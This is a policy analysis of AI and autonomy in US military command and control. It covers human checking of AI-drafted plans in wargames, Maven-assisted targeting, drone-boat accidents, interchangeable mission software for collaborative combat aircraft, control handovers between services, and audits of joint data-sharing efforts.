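Checking a plan properly can take longer than writing one. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, longer than DASH 3's crews took to write a plan from scratch. Even then, one player deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

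Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind current ones. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers may not get any better at finding those that remain. People who rarely find an error tend to stop looking, as the Patriot crews did.

A second War College exercise that month showed a different weakness. Students drafting a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack left out Taiwan, which the instructor thought they should have considered, and the AI system did not mention it either. The exercise shows that a person and an AI system can leave out the same thing, in which case using one to check the other will not reveal the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot by its nature supply an idea of this kind, but one exercise with one model does not establish that.

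More options also mean more work for the reviewer. Reading the 300 options that DASH 2's most productive tools generated for a single problem would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The tools ranked their suggestions, so an operator could look at only the top few, but the ranking would then largely determine the choice. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says he expects a shift towards the human "on the loop", where the computer recommends, prioritises and sequences while the person "will then just make some final decisions". Under Scharre's definitions that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval, but she would have had little part in forming the plan.

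Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command and control programmes, favours keeping each use of AI narrow enough that operators know roughly what a sensible answer looks like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That should make errors easier to catch, but it gives up some of the unexpected combinations across services that make the tools attractive. Software could also do some of the checking. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, notes that current command systems have no built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations, and is developing a simulator for the US Army. A simulator that included cloud cover could reject the infrared weapon in seconds. It would not help if it also lacked weather data, and it could not replace another service's consent.

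### Maven in the war with Iran

The closest public parallel in real operations is the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon platform built mainly by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets, and proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons to strike them. That last function resembles the task in DASH 2. People validate the software's labels, choose the weapon and order the strike.

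American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to CSIS. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. A single reviewer could not have examined each one seriously, but 20 people working in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target, and staffs may have prepared many of the targets long before. Public accounts of the campaign do not include how many people reviewed the software's proposals, how long they took or how many they rejected, so it is impossible to tell whether approval slowed the strikes or became a formality.

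Later figures suggest that finding targets did not always limit the pace of strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day, and cites a statement from the programme that it can now handle 5,000 targets a day. The gap could reflect shortages of aircraft and weapons, the time people took to decide, or a lack of further targets worth hitting.

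Maven's best-documented benefit is that it reduces the number of staff needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of the eliminated work was copying information between systems. But some of those 2,000 people could also have noticed errors, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time good judgement needs.

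Kane and Chaudhry ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate such systems before it deploys them. The bombing of a primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the campaign, shows what is at stake. It killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. That finding does not establish whether Maven proposed the target or what checks people made before they approved it.

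## Autonomy software from several suppliers: US drone boats and drone aircraft

One company often builds an autonomous boat or aircraft while another writes the software that controls where it goes, so the two parts need to be connected, much as the DASH organisers linked planning tools in 2026. Two American tests of drone boats went wrong in 2025, apparently in part because that connection failed, although human error set off at least one of the accidents. The US Air Force has written a standard for the connection in its drone aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

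### Two accidents off California

The tests were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme that began in 2023 and aimed to field thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. One of its boats was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a crewless speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. Two other companies, L3Harris and Anduril, had each written autonomy software for it.

In June 2025, support vessels were towing several GARC drone boats out to sea from a harbour near Port Hueneme. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were far enough from shore. One drone, running L3Harris's software, lurched forward with the towline still attached. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned and came back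 towards him at speed. Another captain put his vessel in the way while a third boat pulled the man out. He escaped serious injury. The episode lasted about three minutes. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The second accident came a few weeks later, in a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation that drew on videos and a dozen people familiar with the programme.

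After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software caused the collision, because Reuters did not report whose software was steering either boat or which company's boat had stalled. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety.

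### Operator, software, engine

An operator sends orders to a boat of this kind by radio. The autonomy software combines each order with sensor readings to choose a course and speed, and the boat's own controls work the engine and steering. The operator can send the wrong order, the software can respond badly to a correct one, or a message can get lost or garbled between the operator and the software or between the software and the controls.

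In the June incident, investigators found that the operator on the dock had accidentally sent the drone a message that disabled the safety lock keeping it out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The disabled lock does not fully explain why autonomy mode came on, and Manson writes only that it "had somehow turned on". The software may have started as soon as the lock was off, or a further command may have been waiting.

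Once active, the software had to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object. That rule is sensible on the open sea but was dangerous under tow. If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, the drone could never get far enough from the towboat, and so dragged it along. This was functional desynchronisation, because the software treated the towboat as an obstacle while its captain was treating the drone as cargo. The software may have been working as its programmers intended. However, the rule does not explain why the drone later turned back towards the man in the water, which suggests a separate fault in the software, the sensors or the controls.

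In terms of C2 integrity, the drone had acted on an order that nobody meant to give, and the captain, who was in the most danger, had no way to take it over or stop it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Those changes should prevent the same mistake and let a towboat captain see when the drone behind him is active, but they do not let him control it.

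The July collision is harder to trace. A software problem apparently stopped the first boat, but it is unclear why the second boat didn't avoid it. Its sensors may have missed the stationary boat, its autonomy software may have ordered a turn that never reached the steering, or someone may have sent it that way expecting the other boat to move. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so this anonymous account is the best public evidence that the connection between the suppliers' systems was at fault.

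Whatever the cause, officials busy with the stalled boat had little time to stop the other one. A boat at 20 knots would cover 80 metres in about eight seconds.

A single supplier could have tested the whole boat itself and might have caught a mismatch between software and steering sooner, though it would not necessarily have prevented the mistake on the dock. Because the Defense Innovation Unit held the L3Harris contract while the Navy was buying boats from BlackSea, each buyer could also have assumed that the other had checked how the parts worked together.

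### Mission autonomy, sold separately

The Air Force is deliberately buying its drone aircraft separately from the software that directs them. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots. In June 2026 the service ordered production of two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It put six companies in a pool to supply the software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

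A-GRA divides an aircraft's software in two. Flight autonomy comes from the aircraft's manufacturer and keeps the aircraft flying safely. Mission autonomy handles tactics and can come from any supplier that follows the standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). Suppose a fighter pilot tells a CCA to patrol an area. The mission software plans the route and sends each turn to the flight software, which moves the control surfaces and limits any manoeuvre that would overstress the airframe. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, calls the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

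Without a standard, programmers would have to adapt each supplier's software to each aircraft, which could mean 12 separate jobs for six suppliers and two aircraft. A-GRA gives every supplier the same interface to build to. Colonel John Dayton said that replacing the operator's display once took four months and now takes under five hours in the laboratory (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). Putting mission software on an unfamiliar aircraft takes longer. The Air Force advertises swaps "in hours rather than months" in its *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, while a Shield AI employee told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration takes weeks. Both may be right if the first installation takes weeks and later changes take hours.

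Autonomy architectures of this kind also draw on a broader message standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI). Version 2.5, which the Air Force released in January 2026 as *open-arsenal/uci*, defines what messages contain and the patterns in which systems exchange them, for use on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyber operations. A programme can adopt only the messages it needs, and the standard does not prescribe how to encode them or what network carries them. An Air Force jet and a Navy ship could therefore both follow UCI and still be unable to exchange messages until their engineers had agreed on which messages, encoding and network to use.

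Dividing flight autonomy from mission software makes faults easier to trace but does not make either part reliable, as a crash in April 2026 showed. General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, came down in the California desert because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes, the autopilot is part of flight autonomy, so General Atomics had to fix the fault and the mission software suppliers were not involved. Flights resumed after six weeks. The company's president told Trimble, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that this new autopilot had made only about 43 flights, against nearly 700,000 for the company's standard one.

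### What the flights have tested

Both prototypes first flew semi-autonomously in 2025, with nobody steering them by stick and throttle. In February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with mission software from Collins Aerospace, carrying out commands from an operator on the ground. Later that month Anduril's YFQ-44A flew a series of tests with Shield AI's Hivemind mission software, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice without landing and repeated the tests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

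The switch is good evidence that A-GRA lets one supplier replace another, which is why the Air Force bought it. It is weaker evidence about joint operations because the two programs ran one at a time, so they did not have to share airspace, divide a task or avoid each other.

The Navy has tested some of the same interfaces. On 11 December 2025, two of its target drones flew with Hivemind over a range in California while a simulated F/A-18 led them and two simulated enemy aircraft approached. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), the F/A-18 sent the drones commands to defend certain patrol areas, and they responded to the intruders. This was closer to a real task than a series of test points. But both drones ran the same software, so the test did not show whether two suppliers' programs would defend a patrol area in the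 same way.

Other flights have tested control from different cockpits. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an airborne General Atomics MQ-20, a stand-in for a CCA, and in May an F-35 on the ground sent commands to one. Jensen's unit flew a multi-day exercise in July to work out tactics, according to AIN (2026), though the Air Force did not name the crewed fighters that took part. Also in July, a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that in December four CCAs were taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

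Most of what is known about these tests comes from the Air Force, the Navy and their suppliers, who all have reasons to stress success. Connecting the software to existing systems may be harder than getting it to fly the aircraft. Aerospace America reports one participant's view that creating AI agents was easier than fitting them to older hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind.

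### What the services have agreed to share

In 2023 the Air Force and Navy agreed to standardise the aircraft architecture, communications links, autonomy architecture and ground control of their future collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 ‘fundamentals’ of CCA drones* (2023). The Marine Corps is also part of the arrangement. In Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a Navy officer listed the four areas slightly differently, as command and control, communications, autonomy and mission systems. Both lists cover the connections between machines and do not commit the services to buying the same aircraft. Brigadier General Dale White said at the time that the services' integrated approach was "not necessarily" about requirements, Defense Daily reported.

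Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, the Navy's director of air warfare, later described a memorandum of agreement among the three services, according to The War Zone's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Eyes ‘Interchangeable’ CCAs with Air Force, Lessons from MQ-25*, he said the Navy would learn from the Air Force's early work before adapting such aircraft to carriers.

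The services have also said they want to hand aircraft to each other. In The War Zone's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled*, Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle described Navy and Air Force units passing control back and forth as needed during a fight. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy was seeking an agreement with the Air Force to allow this. The idea has since spread to allies. A Boeing official said in June 2026 that American and Australian fighter pilots would be technically able to take turns flying the same MQ-28, a Boeing drone, according to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.*

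These statements establish common parts and an ambition to share control, but they do not settle who may order a transfer, what the receiving pilot may change, or who is at fault if something goes wrong during the transfer.

### Handing one aircraft from the Air Force to the Navy

A hypothetical case shows what such an agreement would have to cover. An Air Force F-35 pilot is directing a CCA on patrol over the sea but must leave at 14.00 to refuel. A Navy F/A-18 pilot nearby is due to take over the CCA. Both fighters can exchange messages with it.

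At 13.50 the joint commander, or an officer acting for her, orders the transfer and names the aircraft, the receiving pilot, the time and the purpose. The order changes only who may direct the aircraft from minute to minute. The joint commander has authority over both services throughout, and the Air Force squadron still maintains the CCA and expects it back.

At 13.55 the Air Force pilot passes on the CCA's position, fuel, weapons, current task and limits to the Navy pilot. Suppose it has three limits: stay inside a block of airspace, keep the radar off, and fire only with a pilot's approval. The Navy pilot needs to know who set each limit. The officers who coordinate the airspace set the block, so she must keep to it too. The Air Force pilot may have set the radar rule himself to stay hidden, in which case she can drop it. The rule on firing is Air Force policy for every CCA, and no pilot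 can waive it. If the handover message lists all three only as "limits", she may keep one she does not need or remove one that somebody else is relying on.

She is also still bound by her own service's rules. The carrier group may have told its aircraft to stay out of a corridor that the Air Force had approved for the CCA. A cautious arrangement would keep the stricter rule in force until she explicitly confirmed a change.

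She reads the limits back at 13.58, and the Air Force pilot releases the aircraft at 14.00. From then on, the aircraft should accept orders only from her, and it should confirm the change to both pilots.

Pending approvals to fire are especially dangerous when control changes hands. An Air Force pilot might approve a shot at 13.59, before the target is in range. If the approval survives the transfer, the missile could launch at 14.01 under a Navy pilot who never chose to fire it and may know something about the target that the Air Force pilot did not. The aircraft should therefore cancel every pending approval at the transfer. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that a human operator is solely responsible for the decision to release a weapon. But it also quotes General Dale White, who now oversees the programme, as saying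 that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters", so it matters which pilot defined them.

### If the link drops halfway

Suppose the radio link fails just after 14.00. The Air Force pilot has sent his release, but neither pilot has received the aircraft's confirmation. If the release arrived, the CCA is waiting for orders from the Navy pilot, but if it didn't, the Air Force pilot still controls the aircraft. Neither pilot can tell which is true, and each may reasonably think the other has control.

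Sending more confirmations would not fix this. The sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived, and if the receiver acknowledges it, the acknowledgement becomes the new last message. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

The services can still make the uncertainty harmless. The aircraft can keep the only record of who controls it and reject orders from anyone else. It can also lock its weapons, fly to an agreed holding area and wait there if it receives nothing from its controller for 60 seconds. Because both pilots know this rule, they know where the aircraft is going even if they don't know whose orders it last accepted. The transfer order should also name one service as responsible in the meantime, probably the Air Force, which knows the aircraft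 best.

At 500 knots the CCA covers about eight nautical miles before the 60 seconds are up, so planners have to leave at least that much room around the holding area. They also have to tell nearby air defence crews about it, because an aircraft that stops answering and then turns unexpectedly towards a ship is close to what the Gettysburg's crew thought they were seeing in 2024.

Going to a holding area also leaves a gap in the patrol, which an enemy could create by jamming the link during a handover. Letting the CCA continue its patrol would avoid the gap, but neither pilot could update its guidance. For an unarmed search inside reserved airspace, continuing is probably better. Once the aircraft has a target, holding fire is safer, even though the target may escape. During a lost link, the Air Force cannot literally keep its promise that a human operator "maintains command and control of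 the platform at all times", but it can still keep its promise about weapons if the aircraft keeps them locked.

The Air Force has enlisted Merlin Labs to help develop the part of A-GRA that deals with faults, recovery and changed missions, according to FLYING Magazine's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) still lists robust onboard decisions of this kind among the key challenges for uncrewed aircraft. The services would also have to agree on what the aircraft should do. For example, if a Navy pilot were controlling an Air Force aircraft, the instruction "return to base" could send it across the carrier's landing route.

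### Valid messages, different behaviour

Even with the link working, two suppliers' programs can receive the same valid order and carry it out differently. Suppose a commander tells two CCAs with different mission software to defend neighbouring points at sea, and an enemy aircraft approaches from 60 nautical miles away at 480 knots. One program keeps its CCA near its point until an intruder comes within 20 miles. The other sends its CCA out to meet an intruder as soon as it appears. During the five minutes the enemy takes to cover the first 40 miles, one CCA circles while the other flies outwards, and both correctly report that they are defending. A ship's crew who expect only enemy aircraft that far out may then mistake the second CCA for one.

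Software can easily check whether an order is valid, for example by rejecting a message with no altitude or with a word where a number belongs. A strict standard can also specify whether altitude means height above the sea or above the ground. UCI's exchange patterns should help too, because systems that reply to each other in a fixed way are less likely to misinterpret a message. But none of these measures defines what counts as defending a point. The drone boat's 80-metre rule was presumably valid too, and the message that unlocked the boat evidently passed whatever checks were applied to it.

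One option is to make the order more detailed. A new field could set how far an aircraft may go from the point it defends, so that both CCAs keep to the same limit. They might still break off at different fuel levels, or one might help a neighbour under attack while the other does not. Each new field removes a possible difference in behaviour, but also some of the freedom that makes autonomy useful. With enough fields, the order becomes a flight plan that somebody has to write and keep up to date. Commanders face the same choice between detailed orders and mission command with human subordinates, but people who have trained together can often guess what their commander meant.

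Testing the suppliers' programs together would reveal some differences, but the six suppliers in the Air Force's pool make 15 possible pairs, and five need retesting whenever one supplier changes its software. Changes are likely to be frequent, since rapid updating is a main purpose of A-GRA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, which announced the standard's publication in July 2026, says that suppliers can update mission software without affecting airworthiness, which is valuable for flight safety. But such an update could still make a CCA chase intruders twice as far, and a Navy pilot who had flown with the old version would have no reason to expect the change.

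The Air Force plans to choose one main mission software supplier for its first CCAs by summer 2027. That would remove much of the variety within its own fleet, but the Air Force can still license software from any of the six companies over six years, and the Navy will make its own choice. Relying on one software supplier would also give up the kind of protection the Air Force had in April, when it could continue with Anduril's aircraft after the crash grounded the YFQ-42A.

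Jensen does not expect the programs to be fully interchangeable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, he says of the programs and the aircraft, "They're not equal," and his unit will look for each one's strengths and weaknesses. He also wants pilots to be able to ask a language model after a flight why the software did what it did. That would help a squadron that flies with the same program every week, but a Navy pilot who takes over an Air Force CCA in mid-air needs to know beforehand how its software behaves. A-GRA's "common user experience" could hide this from her, because the display would look the same whichever supplier's software was flying the aircraft.

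## Linking the services: Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The Air Force and Navy's agreement on drone aircraft covers one family of machines. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's much broader attempt to let all the services and their allies share data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Autonomous machines would rely on the same links, but the public evidence is mostly about human staffs and the software they use. The fullest assessment is *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

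### From every sensor to 12 functions

The Pentagon launched the effort in 2019 with a promise to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", a shooter being anything that can attack a target. It worried that most units lacked the data to find and strike large numbers of targets quickly, and that the services were still developing systems without enough thought for sharing data. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see the original aim as unrealistic and unhelpful. Scale is an obvious reason, though GAO's audit does not give the official's own reasons. A thousand sensors and a thousand weapons make a million possible pairs. A submarine rarely needs the view from a tank's gunsight, for example, and most of the other connections would be useless too.

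The Pentagon struggled to replace the slogan with anything as clear. Since 2020 a cross-functional team from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands has coordinated the effort. Its briefings described CJADC2 as "the art and science of decision-making", and stressed that it was neither a programme with a fixed cost and schedule nor a concept with a single end state. That makes progress hard to measure. Even so, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reported that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said a basic version already existed.

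In October 2024 the team finally set out 12 functions that systems under CJADC2 should perform, in four groups:

| Purpose | Functions |
|---|---|
| Know the situation | Handle data shared between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies; compare the people needed with the people available; track targets continuously |
| Plan | Combine the joint force's actions for decision-makers; generate and choose courses of action; fit plans in with those of higher headquarters and other commanders |
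| Direct forces | Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement; pass mission-type orders to subordinates and partners; monitor whether forces are achieving their objectives |
| Work with allies | Share data with allies; include allied forces in courses of action; inform and direct allied forces |

Software can already do much of the work in some of these functions. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, for example, software tools drafted courses of action in under a minute. But commanders and governments have to agree on who holds which authorities before software can do much to manage them.

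### Swivel chairs and service programmes

In a typical operations centre, data arrives from several systems on several screens. Analysts read it, assess it and type it into another system. The Pentagon calls this the "swivel chair" approach. Analysts do this partly because the systems use different formats and hold data at different levels of secrecy. Retyping is slow and keeps the data out of reach of software that could search or combine it.

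In *Mission (Command) Complete*, US Army captain McGiffin (2024) explains that the F-35 and the Army's ground systems were developed with separate communications, so they need intermediaries to exchange information. The Air Force has fitted U-2 spy planes with special equipment to connect its own F-22s and F-35s. McGiffin thinks the services have come to expect such workarounds.

Each military department has its own programme to improve command and control. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System is meant to give commanders current data and AI-supported predictions. It is now part of a larger Battle Network, which combines about 50 Air Force and Space Force programmes, according to Blumenstein's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. The Army's Project Convergence is a series of large experiments that test how new networks and AI could speed up its decisions.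 The Navy's Project Overmatch is building a common naval architecture so that widely scattered ships and aircraft can fight together.

The joint team can coordinate these programmes, but each reports to its own service. McGiffin warned that this could produce a patchwork of systems that only partly work together, although in 2024 he thought the coordination had been effective so far.

### What the auditors found in 2025

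GAO reached a harsher conclusion the following year. From December 2022 to April 2025, its auditors read classified and unclassified plans and interviewed officials from the Joint Staff, the services and all 11 combatant commands, which would use these systems in combat. The audit is strong evidence about how the Pentagon was managing the effort, but weaker evidence about how well the systems worked, because the auditors did not test them.

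They found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or to measure progress. The team had produced strategies, designs and campaign plans, but officials from the Air Force and some of the commands said these had not changed how they thought about command and control. Several commands could not explain how their projects contributed. Officials at Indo-Pacific Command, which covers China, wanted to know which of many approaches to the same problem they should favour.

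The services and commands were therefore working largely in isolation. Central Command and European Command, for instance, each had its own system for sharing data with allies. Separate systems may be reasonable, since the two commands work with different countries, but without a framework nobody could easily tell which differences were useful and which were wasteful.

Some experiments had gone well. The Pentagon's AI office ran one about every three months, using live data on real networks. In one experiment, it connected two large systems so that planners could immediately see whether a course of action would run into supply problems. Previously, Central Command's planners had collected operational and logistical information separately and combined it in documents and slides. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which ran its own experiments, made 62 software updates in ten months during a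 deployment.

Other units were not learning enough from this work. Corps officials said the lack of written guidelines made it hard for others to copy their method, and GAO warned that units might spend time on problems that others had already solved.

### Data that may not cross

Classification is one of the largest barriers, and better equipment would not remove it. Much command and control data is highly classified because it often reveals where forces are or how the United States located an enemy, and each level of classification may have its own networks. A further label, NOFORN, bars all foreigners from access. Officials told GAO about a secret database that was critical to cooperation between Australia, Britain and the United States but carried this label, which bars the Australians and the British from using it.

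Such a label can be difficult to change, even when officials agree that sharing the data would serve American interests. The military departments may decide how to classify their data, but that does not give them the authority to move it between levels. Officials from the services and the commands said this contributed to some of the longest delays.

GAO calls the classification overly restrictive, but most of the officials it interviewed needed the data. Officials who protect the data's sources might favor different limits, since one leak could expose an informant or show an enemy how to hide from a satellite. A partial remedy is to send a target's position without revealing how it was found. Another is "zero trust" security, which checks every person or device that requests access, so that users with different permissions can share a network. Under either approach, someone must still decide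 who may see which data.

The United States cannot link a coalition's networks through its own data-sharing agreements alone, because its allies also need agreements with each other. Combatant command officials gave the example of Australia and Japan. If those two had no agreement with each other, the United States could not put both on the same network, whatever agreements it had with each. In a coalition of the United States and four allies, six of the ten pairs of countries do not include the United States.

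### Obstacles without an owner

The leaders of the joint team told GAO that classification and several other problems were outside their remit. Nobody the auditors interviewed knew of any office working on these problems.

In its audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for spending and progress, find a way to share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first. It said its existing process for managing related programmes together would meet the first once that process matured. GAO agreed this could largely work if the process included clear guidance and a way to track progress. In February 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

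In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a plan to speed up CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The plan had to consider a single manager for the whole effort, with "clear accountability for results". In August an official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department was still evaluating its options. Such a manager could stop two services from buying the same thing, but could not change the intelligence agencies' rules or sign an agreement on Japan's behalf.

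Feinberg's memo also gave Maven, the Palantir platform that American forces used in the war with Iran, a permanent place in the budget. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. The count is vague and comes from an official promoting the system, but it is some of the best evidence that swivel-chair work is shrinking.

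Dependence on one supplier has its own risks. Officials from several organisations had already told GAO they feared the Pentagon could not change software companies without great cost. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main command platform could "lock them in for a decade". The same official pointed out that using Maven to share a picture of the battlefield is fundamentally different from using it to command forces.

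### The Army's own network

While the Pentagon considered its options, the Army began replacing its battlefield network with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit published in August, describes NGC2's four layers. If a soldier's drone spots a tank, for example, radios or satellites in the transport layer carry the report. Computers in the infrastructure layer store it, the data layer makes it available in a common format, and a program in the application layer shows it on a commander's map.

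The Army requested about $3.3 billion for this in fiscal year 2026, more than half of it for transport. It hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. But it had no schedule for which units would get the system each year after 2027, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. Officials put the cost for the first division, the 4th Infantry Division, at over $1 billion. At that price, 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion before counting the corps, though the cost will vary by type of division. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to produce a schedule and a cost estimate, and GAO listed both as open in September.

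In October, meanwhile, the Army gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network to more units, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

The audit is about cost and schedule, but it also contains a warning for joint command. The Army chose Anduril's software for the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's for the 25th, hoping to encourage innovation and keep its options open. It then had to bring the two together, work that Anduril is leading, according to *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end* (Williams, 2026). If two divisions of one army need a separate project to synchronise their systems, the Army and Navy will probably need more than a common list of functions.

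### A joint tool that waited for a service

Every service could use the Joint Fires Network, but none has to pay for it. The network gives commanders a shared picture of targets and lets them plan strikes with weapons from several services. The Pentagon's research and engineering office led development of a prototype with Indo-Pacific Command. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports that officials from that office said the services had not invested enough in the network and that it was unclear which of them would take the lead. The office could try to persuade a service to take over but could not order it to.

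The Air Force secretary announced in 2024 that his department would take charge of the system, and the handover then took months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026) reports that an Air Force-led programme office opened on 1 October 2025, four months before the audit appeared. The Washington Times (2026) statement that the system "languished after prototyping" is therefore out of date, though fair for the period it describes. The office that made the complaint also stood to gain, because the audit suggested that Congress give it the power to review the services' research budgets and certify whether they were adequate.

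Another programme in the same audit shows why a service may hesitate to take part in joint projects. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve paid for experiments meant to help the services' equipment work together. Army officials said they first thought the grants were "free money" on top of their research budget, then learned that the Pentagon would cut other Army research by the same amount. A joint project therefore cost the Army as much as one of its own, although other services would share the benefit. Navy officials complained that the projects chosen did not always match the Navy's priorities. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the programme.

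### The case for separate systems

The Army, Navy and Air Force departments all opposed the proposed budget power, saying it would cause delays, restrict their autonomy and add work. They were objecting to outside control of their money, not to joint networks. There is also a reasonable case for letting them build separate systems.

The services fight in different conditions. An Army command post may have to pack up and move within minutes, before enemy artillery finds it, so its equipment must be light and able to survive mud. A warship carries its command centre with it but may need to stay off the radio for long periods to avoid detection. A single network that suited both perfectly would be difficult to design, and separate networks would be better than a shared one that suited neither.

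Some needs are also too urgent to wait for a joint design. The war in Ukraine convinced the US Army that its large command posts were too easy to destroy. As a stopgap, the Army bought a set of mostly commercial equipment, called C2 Fix, and fielded it to three divisions and part of a fourth. Soldiers who needed to move their headquarters could hardly have waited the almost five years that the joint team took to produce its list of 12 functions.

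Separate networks may also be more resilient, since a software fault or cyber-attack that disables one may leave the others working. If two networks each have a 10 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. But the second network is a backup only if it can carry the first one's messages, so an Army unit whose network has failed would need to be able to join the Navy's.

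So the argument for resilience supports separate systems that can connect to each other, rather than complete independence. The Pentagon's AI office has come to a similar view. It told GAO that it would link the department's existing data stores rather than put all the data in a single one. The services would keep their own equipment but have to agree on formats and on what each message means, as the suppliers of drone aircraft software do.

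### What faster data can fix

McGiffin describes a "battle network" as a chain, connected by communications, in which sensors find something, processors analyse it, a decider chooses what to do and an effector, such as a missile launcher, carries it out. In a tank, a few people sitting together do all of this. CJADC2 would let the parts belong to different services, so that an Army radar could find a target for a Navy ship.

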